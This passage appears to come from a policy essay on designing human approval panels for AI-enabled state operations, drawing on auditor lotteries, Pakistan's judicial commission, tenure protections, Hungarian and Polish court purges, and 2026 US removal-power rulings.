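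The experiment made all four changes at once, so its results cannot be attributed to random assignment alone. The researchers argue that the changes depended on each other, because a factory could have bribed its assigned auditor if no one repeated the measurements, and auditors known for leniency would still have won business without random assignment. False reporting continued even with all four changes in place. Auditors still reported far more plants just below the particulate limit than the repeat measurements showed. Approval panels could copy the random assignment and central pay fairly easily, but the accuracy checks would be harder to copy because no physical measurement can show whether an official should have refused an order.

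Mayors across Italy chose the auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets until a 2011 reform introduced random assignment. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare towns that had switched with towns still waiting. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31 percent to under 1 percent, and the share with a local politician's surname from 7 to 1 percent. Debt repayments rose by 9 percent and net budget surpluses by 8 percent, mainly because towns collected more property tax.

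Both who the auditors were and what they expected seem to have mattered. In small towns the improvement came largely from auditors new to municipal work. Large towns, which could draw only auditors who already had such experience, improved too. The gains were also greater where the last auditor the mayor chose could still have been reappointed. All these measures reflect what the national government wanted from the towns, so they are better evidence that auditors stopped serving mayors than that residents were better off.

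A lottery is only as good as the list of eligible people. If a leader has already filled the list so that just 2 of the 100 officials in the earlier example would refuse, a panel of ten will include at least one of them only 19 percent of the time. A lottery also ignores skill. An earlier abstract of Vannutelli's paper reports larger effects where auditors had more expertise, and raises the possibility of a trade-off between unbiased auditors and well-informed ones. The trade-off could be severe for AI systems, since nearly all of the few people who understand a military system may work for the same ministry. Leaders who lose the power to choose may also win some of it back, as mayors of large Italian towns did in 2019, when they regained the choice of the audit committee's head.

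### Legislative consent and rival parties

Under the US Constitution, the president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them. Hess (2022), in *Presidents Trumping the Courts*, says this division was designed to protect judicial independence, and argues that changes in the political system and in the president's power have since undermined it.

Requiring the legislature's consent to appointments constrains a president only if the legislature would reject someone he wants. If his own party controls the chamber and its members need his support, their approval may add little, just as a second veto player with identical preferences adds nothing. Even a hostile chamber can choose only from the names he sends, and if it rejects one loyalist, he can nominate another who is less well known. Consent also doesn't stop an official from expecting favours from the president, because she will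 need him to nominate her again if she wants a higher post.

Rival parties can share appointments by each filling some of the seats. The members may be as partisan as any that a single leader would choose, but they are loyal to different parties. The opposition's appointees can block an order to arrest the opposition if every member must approve it, but a party with one more seat can outvote them if a majority is enough. Another arrangement requires both parties to agree on every appointee. This keeps out open loyalists, but it may also keep out anyone with a record of refusing orders, because each party can imagine having its own orders refused. Neither arrangement does much to protect people whom both parties dislike, and both fail if a leader can ban or buy the main opposition party and so gain control of its seats.

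### Pakistan's judicial commission

A professional commission takes at least part of the choice away from politicians. In April 2010 Pakistan's Eighteenth Amendment took the appointment of senior judges from the president and gave it to a commission in which judges held most of the seats. The government won about half of its high court cases before the change and about 40 percent afterwards. But military rule had ended only two years earlier, and the president lost other powers at the same time, so the drop alone is weak evidence that the commission made judges more independent.

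Mehmood (2021), in *The impact of Presidential appointment of judges*, used judges' ages to separate the reform's effect from those of other changes. High court judges must retire at 62. Some benches happened to have judges who turned 62 in 2010 and whom the commission replaced, while others had no vacancy that year and kept judges a president had chosen. Mehmood compared these benches before and after the reform, using 8,446 cases decided between 1986 and 2019. A law firm coded whether the state had won each case.

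For every 10% of a bench's judges that the commission replaced, the state's share of wins fell by about 2 percentage points. The fall was 3 points in disputes over land the government had seized and 2.3 points in human rights cases. The replacements had no effect in ordinary criminal cases, where politicians had little at stake. Retirements from 2007 to 2009, when presidents still filled the vacancies, also had no effect, so the arrival of new judges alone does not explain the result.

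Most of the evidence supports selection as the explanation. The two groups of judges were similar in age, religion, gender and experience, but the commission's appointees were about 35 percent less likely to have held office in the lawyers' associations, where candidates run for political parties, and about 15 percent less likely to have stood for a provincial or national assembly. Judges appointed by presidents did not rule differently after the commission's appointees joined them. However, that last test compares benches, so it cannot detect a change that affected all of them alike, and after 2010 every high court judge who hoped to join the Supreme Court needed the commission's support.

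Justice does not necessarily improve when the government loses more cases. The law firm's coders rated more of the later decisions as correct, but the judgments they read showed the judges' names. Mehmood also estimates that the reform prevented land seizures worth about 390 million dollars a year. That estimate assumes the effect would hold if the commission replaced every judge, and only 11.5 percent of judges reached retirement age in 2010.

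The old system also limited the president's choice of judges. According to *Judicial Appointments in Pakistan*, courts could review a president's reasons for departing from the recommendations he received. Parliament passed the reform partly to dilute the judiciary's "unchallenged powers" over appointments. The study therefore compares two mixed systems, and it may understate how much protection a country would gain by taking the choice from a president who could appoint anyone he wanted.

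### When someone captures the commission

Two obvious objections to commissions are that their members may keep choosing people like themselves and that a government may take the commissions over. Both objections have come up in Pakistan.

The 2010 amendment also set up a parliamentary committee, with four members from the government and four from the opposition, to confirm the commission's nominees. By December another amendment had given judges a larger majority on the commission and allowed it to overrule the committee. The Supreme Court weakened the committee further, and an opinion writer in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn objected that judges did not become more independent simply by grabbing more authority. Judges who choose their own successors can pass on shared prejudices, and outsiders have few ways to correct them. Mehmood found no sign that the commission's appointees favoured large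 companies over the state, but could not test for every kind of shared bias.

The takeover came with the Twenty-Sixth Amendment in 2024. Dawn's *Post-26th judiciary*, also an opinion piece, reports that judges are now a minority on the commission and that the government's view has consistently prevailed there. A parliamentary committee now selects the chief justice from three senior judges. Salahuddin Ahmed, a former president of a provincial bar association, warned in The Express Tribune that this would start a "rat race" among senior judges to show loyalty to the government. If he is right, the amendment changes the behaviour of judges who took office long before it passed.

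A commission is harder to misuse than a president's sole power of appointment, even if a government can capture it. A president who appoints alone doesn't need anyone's permission to misuse that power. To capture its commission, Pakistan's government had to amend the constitution, which happens in public and takes two-thirds of both houses of parliament. A government with a large enough majority can do that, but it has to win over many more people than a president who signs a letter of appointment.

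A commission can be harder to capture if judges, the government, the opposition and the legal profession each choose some of its members and none of them holds a majority, because neither the judges nor the government can then fill a post alone. Every arrangement still requires somebody to choose the commission's members, but a country can divide that choice among bodies that are unlikely to want the same candidate.

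Slow turnover should also protect the courts, because a captured commission can normally replace judges only as they retire. Pakistan's new commission did not have to wait, because it could also decide which sitting judges heard constitutional cases. The Express Tribune reports that observers saw most of the judges it chose as aligned with the government. Whoever controls these assignments can, like Corbett, choose the judges after learning what the case is about. A body that appoints gatekeepers should therefore not also decide which of them handle a particular order. A simple alternative is to assign cases to judges at random, subject only to workload, as Pakistan's high courts did in the years Mehmood studied.

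## Protection from removal, length of term and pay

An official may still sign an unlawful order, however fairly a lottery or commission chose her, if refusing would cost her the job. Let p be the amount by which refusing raises her chance of dismissal, L what she would lose with the post, and C the cost of complying, which includes a bad conscience, the risk of later prosecution and damage to her reputation. If she weighs only these things, she refuses when

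p × L < C

Suppose her post pays $60,000 a year more than the best job she could find elsewhere and she has five years left to serve, so dismissal would cost her $300,000. Suppose also that she would give up at most $100,000 to avoid signing. If the president can dismiss her at will, and refusing raises her chance of dismissal by 80 percentage points, a refusal costs her $240,000 on average and she signs. Real officials don't calculate this way, and some would refuse no matter how much they stood to lose, but the comparison shows what each legal protection changes.

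| Terms of her post | Expected cost of refusing | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal at will, five years left | $240,000 | Signs |
| Dismissal at will, ten years left | $480,000 | Signs |
| Dismissal only for cause, five years left | $60,000 | Refuses |
| Dismissal only for cause, ten years left | $120,000 | Signs |
| Dismissal at will, five years left, with a right to return to a career post | $60,000 | Refuses |
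| Dismissal only for cause, one year left, president decides on six more | $300,000 | Signs |

For-cause protection lowers p, here from 0.8 to 0.2, because the president needs a reason that a court would accept. It doesn't lower p to zero, because he can still invent misconduct or look for it in her old expense claims. The protection also works only if courts will enforce it against a president, and US courts have become less willing to do so for executive officials.

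A right to return to a career post lowers L. In the table, the career post pays only $15,000 a year less than the panel, so a panel member would lose little money even if she were almost certain to be dismissed. This right would suit a police officer or ministry lawyer who joins the panel for a few years. It fails if the president can send her to a post nobody wants.

A long term delays an official's need for a new job, and she may outlast the president. But it also gives her more to lose if she is dismissed. In the example, an official with ten years left signs even under a for-cause rule. Longer terms therefore need stronger protection against dismissal.

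A president who cannot dismiss an official may be able to cut her pay instead. If he can withhold $30,000 a year for five years, refusing to sign an order costs her $150,000, so she signs. Guaranteed pay removes this threat, and the guarantee need not forbid every cut. In *Commission v Poland (Independence of the Supreme Court)* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union recalled that it had accepted a reduction in Portuguese judges' pay because the cut was small, temporary and part of a wider measure that did not single them out. A guaranteed budget for the panel also matters, because an official with secure pay but no money for lawyers or engineers may be willing to refuse orders but unable to tell which ones she should refuse.

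Staggered terms limit how many posts one president can fill, though they don't change each official's incentives. If ten officials serve ten-year terms and one term ends each year, a president who fills every vacancy has chosen eight of the ten after eight years. The other two can still stop an order if all ten must approve it. If six approvals are enough, the president has chosen enough officials by the sixth year. If all ten terms ended on the same date, the president in office then could replace the whole panel at once.

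### Renewable terms

Protection from dismissal lasts only as long as the term. The official in the last row of the table has one year left, and the president decides whether she gets six more. If refusing lowers her chance of renewal from 90 to 10 percent, it costs her $288,000 on average, on top of the small risk of dismissal. The president can let her term run out without accusing her of anything or giving a reason.

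A bar on reappointment removes that risk. In 2010, judges at the European Court of Human Rights moved from renewable terms to a single nine-year term. The change applied to sitting judges, which makes it easier to separate the effect of hoping for reappointment from the effect of how governments had chosen them. *Shaping the Bench* (Hermansen and Naurin, 2023) cites a study in which judges deferred significantly less to their home states after the reform, although judges had already differed widely before it. Molbæk-Steensig, in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, found that under the new terms judges wrote more separate opinions criticising the states that had appointed them, and fewer defending those states.

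Judges at the EU's own Court of Justice still serve six-year renewable terms. Carl Baudenbacher, who has written a book on judges' independence, argues in the Norwegian lawyers' magazine Advokatbladet that the possibility of reappointment compromises their independence. Hermansen and Naurin, who question this view, examined all 248 occasions between 1952 and 2020 when a government could have reappointed a judge to the court. A judge's chances of reappointment fell significantly if the government had changed during her term, and they fell more the further the new government's politics were from the old one's. Judges who had held influential positions within the court were more likely to be reappointed if the court had awarded those positions selectively, so governments were partly relying on colleagues' assessments of the judges.

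The court keeps its judges' votes secret, so a government cannot easily punish a judge for how she voted. Judges whose politics the new government disliked still lost their posts, but because their votes were secret, they had little to gain by voting to please it. A judge may face a high risk of losing her post while her vote hardly changes that risk, and only the change counts toward p in the comparison above. An approval panel could also vote in secret, but this would protect a lone refuser less well if the president responded to any refusal by declining to renew everyone.

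### Judges who expect a new government

Even an official whom the current ruler cannot remove has to consider the next ruler, who may repeal or ignore her protection. Argentina's constitution guarantees Supreme Court justices their posts for life, but *The Logic of Strategic Defection* (Helmke 2002) reports that their average tenure after Juan Perón's presidency was 5.6 years, compared with 16.3 years for American justices. The military replaced the whole court after its coup in 1976, and Raúl Alfonsín's elected government replaced it again in 1983.

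The main threat to the justices therefore came from the next government, which had no reason to keep its opponents' judges. Helmke reasoned that insecure judges would start ruling against a government once it looked likely to lose power, mostly in cases its successor cared about. To test this, Helmke coded 7,562 individual votes from 1976 to 1995 in cases where the state was a party or where someone challenged a decree of the sitting executive.

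Under military rule, justices voted against the government 36 percent of the time up to 1980. The share rose to 48 percent in 1982 and 46 percent in 1983, as the regime collapsed. Under Alfonsín it rose from about 37 percent to an average of 47 percent in his last two years in office, when inflation and strikes had crippled his government. His successor, Carlos Menem, was popular and heading for re-election at the end of his first term, and the share fell from 40 percent in 1993 to about 25 percent.

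The pattern was clearest in cases about executive decrees, where justices opposed the military in less than a quarter of votes in 1981 and about half in the next two years. It was weaker in cases that the government had appealed, and in 1988 opposition in those cases fell. Helmke had no separate measure of what the justices believed, and they may also have turned against unpopular governments to win public support. Still, the military's own appointees had ruled for it while it was strong, so a change in who they expected to govern next explains their later opposition more naturally than a change in their beliefs. Opposing the military did not help them much, since none of them remained on the court after 1983.

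An official deciding whether to refuse an order may also consider who will rule next. Suppose she loses the same $300,000 whether she refuses a president who stays in power or obeys one who then loses it, and she would still pay $100,000 to avoid signing. She refuses if she thinks his chance of losing power is above one in three. Officials without secure posts may therefore stop a failing leader but obey a strong one, who is more dangerous. During a coup, officials have to guess whether it will succeed. If AI-controlled forces already hold the capital, officials may well conclude that the coup has succeeded and that the law guaranteeing their posts will soon disappear.

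### Written guarantees and actual independence

Argentina's life tenure shows how far practice can differ from a constitution, and researchers disagree about how common such gaps are. Some cross-country studies find no relationship between written protections and actual independence, while others find a close one. These studies usually code the constitution for rules on matters such as selection, tenure, removal and pay. They measure actual independence with a score based largely on expert ratings of whether judges decide freely and whether governments obey them.

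Melton and Ginsburg argue in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014) that the studies disagree because protections work in combination. Using a larger dataset, they found that only the rules on selecting and removing judges improved independence in practice, and that each worked best alongside the other. Guarantees of pay or long tenure had no such effect on their own.

Better selection and protection from removal could have a much larger effect together than separately. Suppose an official stops an order only if she is both willing and free to refuse, and each has an independent probability of 0.2. She then refuses 4 percent of the time. If better selection raises the first probability to 0.6, she refuses 12 percent of the time, and protection from removal has the same effect if it raises the second to 0.6. With both, she refuses 36 percent of the time. A study that looked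 at each guarantee separately could easily conclude that neither did much.

Political competition may also explain part of the relationship. Boston, Carlson and colleagues use a game-theoretic model in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* to argue that competition within a legislature can make courts more independent in practice. Countries where parties regularly alternate in power may both write strong protections and respect them. If so, copying the text of those protections to a country with one dominant party would achieve less than the comparisons suggest. The scores, like voting records, also mostly reflect routine business, so they are weak evidence of how judges would respond to an abusive order.

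### Forcing out judges without dismissing them

A leader who wants to remove protected officials rarely needs to dismiss them individually. A law can change all their positions at once without accusing anyone, so a rule that allows dismissal only for cause may never apply.

Hungarian judges could serve until the age of 70, a limit that dated from 1869. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to replace the constitution. From 1 January 2012 judges had to retire at 62. The European Commission (2013) estimated that around 274 judges and prosecutors were forced out. Halmai (2018) reports in *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges* that they included 20 of the 74 Supreme Court judges and four of the five appeal court presidents. Parliament had also frozen judicial appointments in June 2011, so the old Supreme Court president could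 not fill leadership posts before the new system began.

Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down the new age limit in July 2012, but by then every affected judge had left. Orbán insisted that the system would stay, and the president said he had no power to reverse the decision releasing them. In November the EU's Court of Justice also ruled against Hungary, for age discrimination. Its press release, *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012), explains that the judges had no time to prepare for pensions at least 30 percent below their salaries. The government had defended the law as a way to standardise retirement ages, yet it was about to raise the general retirement age from 62 to 65 gradually, over eight years.

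Because the EU court treated the matter as discrimination, Hungary could comply by lowering the retirement age more slowly and compensating the judges. A 2013 law offered to reinstate them, but court leaders could regain their leadership posts only if nobody had filled them. Halmai reports that all 164 judges who sued won. Only 56 asked to return, and others already held most of the leadership posts, so the government replaced much of the judiciary's leadership despite repeatedly losing in court.

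András Baka, the president of Hungary's Supreme Court, was too young to be forced out by the new retirement age. He had publicly criticised it, along with other changes to the courts. The new constitution renamed the Supreme Court the Curia and ended his term three and a half years early, although the court's structure and powers had hardly changed. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had violated his rights to a fair trial and to free expression. It could award him money but not reinstate him. His deputy lost his post in the same way, and Hungary's Constitutional Court upheld that removal by eight votes to seven.

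Poland tried a similar method in 2018, when it lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. This immediately affected 27 of the 72 judges, including the court's First President, whose six-year constitutional term had almost two years left. A judge who wanted to stay could ask the country's president for three more years, and later for another three, but the president was free to refuse. In effect, judges nearing 65 went from having secure tenure to having a term that one politician could decide whether to renew.

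The Polish government argued that it was aligning judges with other workers, that the retired judges kept their titles and pay, and that 17 of the 27 had joined the court when the limit was already 65. The EU court rejected these arguments because the judges had to retire at the general age, whereas other workers could choose to. It also saw little sense in lowering the limit by five years and then letting the president extend it by six, unless the aim was to keep some judges and remove others. This time the court ruled directly on judicial independence, and held that Poland had violated the principle that judges cannot be removed. As Kirst describes, it later ruled against Poland's retirement ages for ordinary judges too.

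The European Commission asked the court to suspend the Polish law and forbid replacements while the case continued, and the court's vice-president provisionally granted the request 17 days later. Poland then passed a law that reinstated the judges from January 2019, six months before the final judgment. In Hungary, other people had taken many of the posts before the rulings came. Timing was probably not the only difference between the two cases, but it suggests that approval panels should let nobody sign in a removed member's place until a court has ruled on the removal.

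A government can also add members to a body instead of removing the existing ones. Argentina's Supreme Court had five members until Menem's government raised the number to nine in 1990. Two justices also resigned, so Menem appointed six of the nine. The Polish reform likewise let the president add posts to the Supreme Court. Enlargement can work well against a body that decides by majority, but not against a panel whose members must all approve, because the existing members can still refuse.

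Reassignment is less visible than removal. Under Hungary's new system, the head of a national judicial office could promote or demote any sitting judge, who had no legal way to contest the decision. For several months in 2013, the same official could also move a case to any court she chose. Judges affected by such decisions keep their titles and salaries, but a demotion still punishes them, and moving a case takes away the decision for which their independence mattered. Cutting a panel's staff budget can also effectively take decisions away from its members, if they no longer have time to examine most of the orders they receive.

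### Tenure for the incompetent and the captured

All these protections also cover officials who are lazy, corrupt or unable to understand what an AI system is recommending. A ruling party can also fill protected posts with loyalists shortly before it loses an election, and those loyalists can then obstruct its successors for years.

Hungary faced this problem in 2026. In April Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, defeated Fidesz and won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament. The country's president, Tamás Sulyok, and the head of the Constitutional Court, Péter Polt, stayed on despite Magyar's calls for them to go. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) describes Magyar's solution, a constitutional amendment that ended the president's term and required Constitutional Court judges to retire at 70, which was Polt's age. Windisch's *Polt Péterrel együtt négy alkotmánybírót cserél le egy csapásra a Tisza*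 (2026) counts four constitutional judges whom the plan would replace at once, and Domány's *Nem csak négyen kényszerülnek távozni az Alkotmánybíróságból* (2026) points out that the age limit would later cut short the terms of others.

Parliament passed the amendment in July (n-tv, *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental*, 2026). Sulyok approved the law that removed him. He said that respect for the letter of the law left him no choice (The Irish Times, *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026).

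Human Rights Watch accepted that the new government had a mandate to undo Fidesz's "arbitrary stacking" of institutions, but objected to the method, which gave the public five days to comment and resembled what Fidesz had done in 2011. Fidesz had also lifted an age limit in 2013 so that five constitutional judges it favoured could stay. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) calls the removals perilous but necessary for the rule of law.

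Both judgments seem reasonable, but the same law can remove an independent judge or a captured one. Officials are protected only until the next landslide if every new majority may decide which of them are captured. But if nobody may decide, a party that fills the posts before it loses an election can keep control of them afterwards.

Fixed single terms reduce the problem without requiring anyone to judge an official's loyalties. A captured official leaves on a known date and has no renewal to seek in the meantime. If terms are staggered, a new government can expect some of its predecessor's choices to leave each year. But on a panel that needs everyone's agreement, a single holdover could block lawful operations until her term ends, which might be nearly a decade. Shorter terms would reduce that delay but let each president choose more of the panel.

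Officials can still be removed for serious faults if the person they check does not control the removal. The EU court's judgment on Poland allows a state to dismiss a judge for incapacity or a serious breach of duty. The rules must define the offences and penalties, involve an independent body in the decision, and give the judge a right of defence and a chance to challenge the result in court. If similar rules covered the ten approving officials, the president could submit evidence that one of them never reads the files, but another institution would decide whether to dismiss her. Refusing an order would not count as evidence against her.

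This arrangement protects little if one party has also filled the removing body. Hungary's constitution already allowed for the president's impeachment, but the Constitutional Court would have conducted it, and Fidesz majorities had chosen many of its judges. The power to remove therefore has to be divided among different appointers, much like the power to appoint. A government that wants to change tenure rules can also apply the change only to future appointees, or let serving officials choose whether to accept it, as the EU court said Poland could have done with its judges. In Hungary, that would have left Polt in office until his term ended.

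## When one president can dismiss nearly every executive official

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court largely stopped enforcing laws that protect the people who run federal agencies from being fired without cause. The ruling addressed a century-old dispute that began when a postmaster was fired.

### From a postmaster to a trade commissioner

An 1876 law required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss certain postmasters. Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for his lost pay. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, ruled against Myers. The Constitution gives the executive power to the president and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Taft reasoned that since no one could do that alone, a president must be able to choose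 the people who act for him and dismiss those he can no longer take responsibility for.

Nine years later the Court made a large exception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had five members with seven-year terms, and a president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative whom Herbert Hoover had appointed, without giving any of those reasons. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the salary he had lost. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the justices unanimously sided with the estate. They called the Commission's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", which put it outside the president's executive power. They also observed that an official can't be relied on to resist someone who can dismiss her at will.

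Congress created dozens of commissions modeled on the FTC, but later rulings weakened the legal reasoning behind them. In 1988 the Court upheld job protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, but conceded that the FTC's powers were at least partly executive. In 2010 it struck down a double layer of protection, and in 2020 it struck down protection for the head of an agency with a single director. That left two exceptions to the president's power of dismissal, one for expert commissions and one for some "inferior officers", who hold limited authority under a superior who reports to the president.

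### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts began, like Taft, with the words that give "the executive Power" to one president. Roberts argued that the president would no longer hold that power if other officials could use it against his wishes. He also relied on the first Congress, which in 1789 worded the laws creating the first departments on the assumption that the president could already dismiss their heads. The FTC now enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies,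 and the majority held that all of this is executive work. The ruling thus adopts much of the unitary executive theory.

The majority's history bears directly on approval panels, because governors in most American states of the 1780s could act only with a council's consent. The framers knew this model and rejected it. Charles Pinckney, a delegate to the convention that wrote the Constitution, warned that an able council would thwart a president and a weak one would give him something to hide behind. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention dismissal, and that *Myers* concerned a law requiring the Senate's consent to a dismissal, not a law requiring a good reason for one.

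The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. Sotomayor lists the regulators of nuclear power, energy supply and dangerous products among the bodies likely to lose their independence. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Trump had already dismissed Democratic members of other independent agencies.

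The majority did not decide whether Congress may protect judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court from dismissal, and it did not discuss inferior officers or career staff. Its reasoning could apply to those officers and staff, since the majority quotes James Madison's "chain of dependence", which runs from the lowest officers up to the president. At the hearing, the government's lawyer did not deny that the reasoning extends to inferior officers. The majority said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work.

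### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court ruled five to four in favour of Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president may dismiss them only for cause. In August 2025 the head of a housing agency accused Cook of mortgage fraud. Trump demanded her resignation on social media and dismissed her days later. The ruling left in force an order that keeps her in office while her lawsuit continues.

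The immediate reason was procedural, as Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The majority also held that courts may review a president's claim to have cause, and that the misconduct must be fairly serious, taking into account how far it bears on the governor's duties. Otherwise, Roberts wrote, any past misstep could become a pretext for removal, and a governor would know this when deciding how to vote. A for-cause rule needs these limits if it is to protect anyone. But Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that the justices did not fully define cause and that Trump may try again.

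Roberts cited history to justify the different treatment. The First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, had directors who answered to private stockholders, because the founders feared that even a suspicion of political meddling would ruin the banks' credit. The government had not disputed that the Federal Reserve's governors may be protected from dismissal. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the ruling against Slaughter, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions, and Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy.

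The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far to the president's power to dismiss high-level officials, and suggests that future exceptions may depend on whether a body has a predecessor from the founding era. A panel that approves AI operations has no obvious predecessor. Congress probably could not protect such a panel by placing it inside the Federal Reserve either because, according to a footnote in *Cook*, the ruling does not cover new regulatory powers with only a weak connection to monetary policy.

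### Ten signatures from people the president can dismiss

Congress can still require ten executive officials to approve before an AI system carries out mass arrests. But officials who decide whether the executive may act are very likely using executive power themselves, so the president can probably dismiss them. If so, they all answer to the president, even if several institutions helped choose them, and the extra approvals add little protection.

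Reserving seats for the opposition does little to limit a president who can dismiss the people who hold them. The law allows no more than three of the FTC's five members to come from one party. After the dismissals of March 2025, it had two members, both Republicans, and no rule required the president to fill the other seats.

Congress has better tools in the rules for how a body makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of sitting members, or more than a simple majority of votes. Suppose a panel has five members, three of them from the president's party, and four must approve an operation. If the president dismisses the other two, the remaining three cannot approve anything until the Senate confirms a replacement, so the dismissals delay him without getting him the fourth vote. The rule fails if he can install temporary members or if a loyal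 Senate confirms anyone he names. It could also leave the panel unable to approve urgent, lawful operations.

A court might also reject such a rule. Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning against a president subject to the "control and co-operation of others". The Congressional Research Service says the Court has never questioned ordinary procedural rules for agencies. A procedure designed to let officials block the president would be a harder case.

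The Sinking Fund Commission of 1790 suggests another approach. It included the Chief Justice and the Vice President alongside cabinet members, and Sotomayor considers it partly independent. Roberts replies that a president could have removed those two from the commission, though not from their main posts, but he accepts that the president could not have replaced the removed Chief Justice with another. Even on Roberts's reading, such members lose little by refusing the president, because they return to a secure office. If the panel also cannot act while their seats are empty, the president gains nothing by removing them. It is uncertain whether today's Court would accept this arrangement for arrests or the use of troops.

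### Who still has protection in late 2026

| Official | Can the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|
| Heads of departments and, probably, most commissioners | Yes, for any reason |
| Federal Reserve governors | Only for cause, after notice and a chance to respond |
| About 8,000 career staff in policy posts | Yes, under a 2026 order that opponents are challenging in court |
| Other career staff | By statute, only for cause; the administration claims a constitutional power to ignore this |
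| Inspectors general | Yes, but he must first give Congress his reasons |
| Military officers | He can take away their post, but in peacetime not their commission without a court-martial |
| Life-tenured federal judges | No; only Congress can remove them, by impeachment |

Career staff have lost job protections. In February 2026 OPM, the government's personnel office, created a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career posts that influence policy, saying this would make government more responsive to voters. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* explains that the rule also cancelled a 2024 guarantee that staff could appeal if they were moved into such a category against their will. In June the president placed about 8,000 people in the category, making them at-will employees, and agencies had a week to carry this out, according to Wagner (2026), in *Trump’s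 edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*. An abandoned 2020 version might have covered hundreds of thousands, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Civil Service Jolt Crafted With Eye on Legal Challenges* describes the new order as narrower than many expected. White House officials deny any imminent plan to extend it. Protect Democracy's *Nonprofit groups file amended complaint in suit to preserve merit-based civil service* (2026) describes one of the lawsuits against it.

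The administration has also dismissed career staff outside this category, citing Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers. Some of them were immigration judges, who despite their title work for the Justice Department. In June 2026 a federal appeals court agreed to have all its judges hear their case, a rare step meant for the most important cases (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). The case had not yet been heard in September, when *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason* (Candela, 2026), written for a group that supports the dismissed staff, called it perhaps the most important case for federal employees since 1883.

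Lower courts have been more favourable to employees. In October Judge Jesse Furman ruled that such dismissals violate civil service law and the separation of powers, saying the government's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner (2026), in *Judge*). In December another judge let an immigration judge's lawsuit proceed (Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). Most career staff therefore still have formal protection. But they normally appeal first to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the president dismissed one of its members in 2025. The Supreme Court let that dismissal take effect while she challenged it.

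Inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies, had weaker protection to begin with. The president may dismiss one for almost any reason if he explains it to Congress 30 days ahead. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without doing so. A federal judge ruled that September that Trump had broken the law, but did not reinstate them, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. An inspector general also can investigate and report on an operation but cannot stop it.

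A general's commission gives her a rank and a career, but not a say in any particular operation. The president can move her to another post and ask her successor to approve the operation. In February 2025 he removed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, without a court-martial. So the only people in the table whom the president cannot dismiss at all work outside the executive branch.

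### A model trained on the president's wishes

The power to dismiss agency heads doesn't by itself give a president control of the millions who work under them. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein thinks such practical limits have constrained presidents more than law has, and estimates that even the most studious president can follow only 20 or 30 major issues.

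Rozenshtein expects AI to remove much of that friction. A government could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then require staff to check every memo and decision against it. The model would in effect give the president a position on matters he had never considered, such as wetlands permits or organic food labels. Aides could keep it accurate by regularly showing him a sample of its decisions and correcting it. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein calls such a system an "oracle" that officials must consult before acting.

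An oracle would weaken approval panels even if nobody were dismissed. Officials could no longer delay an order on the grounds that it is unclear. The oracle could also flag each departure from the president's wishes immediately, which would make the threat of dismissal credible for thousands of minor officials whom no president has time to watch. If ten officials all consulted the same oracle before signing, their approvals would amount to little more than one independent opinion.

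Goldsmith doubts that a model could predict a president so well. In September 2025, the US military struck a boat near Venezuela twice, and Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. The commander might not have learned that from a model. Rozenshtein concedes that Trump's preferences are unstable, but replies that an oracle only has to predict them better than distant officials do now. The oracle would also make the most difference in routine decisions that the president's close advisers never see.

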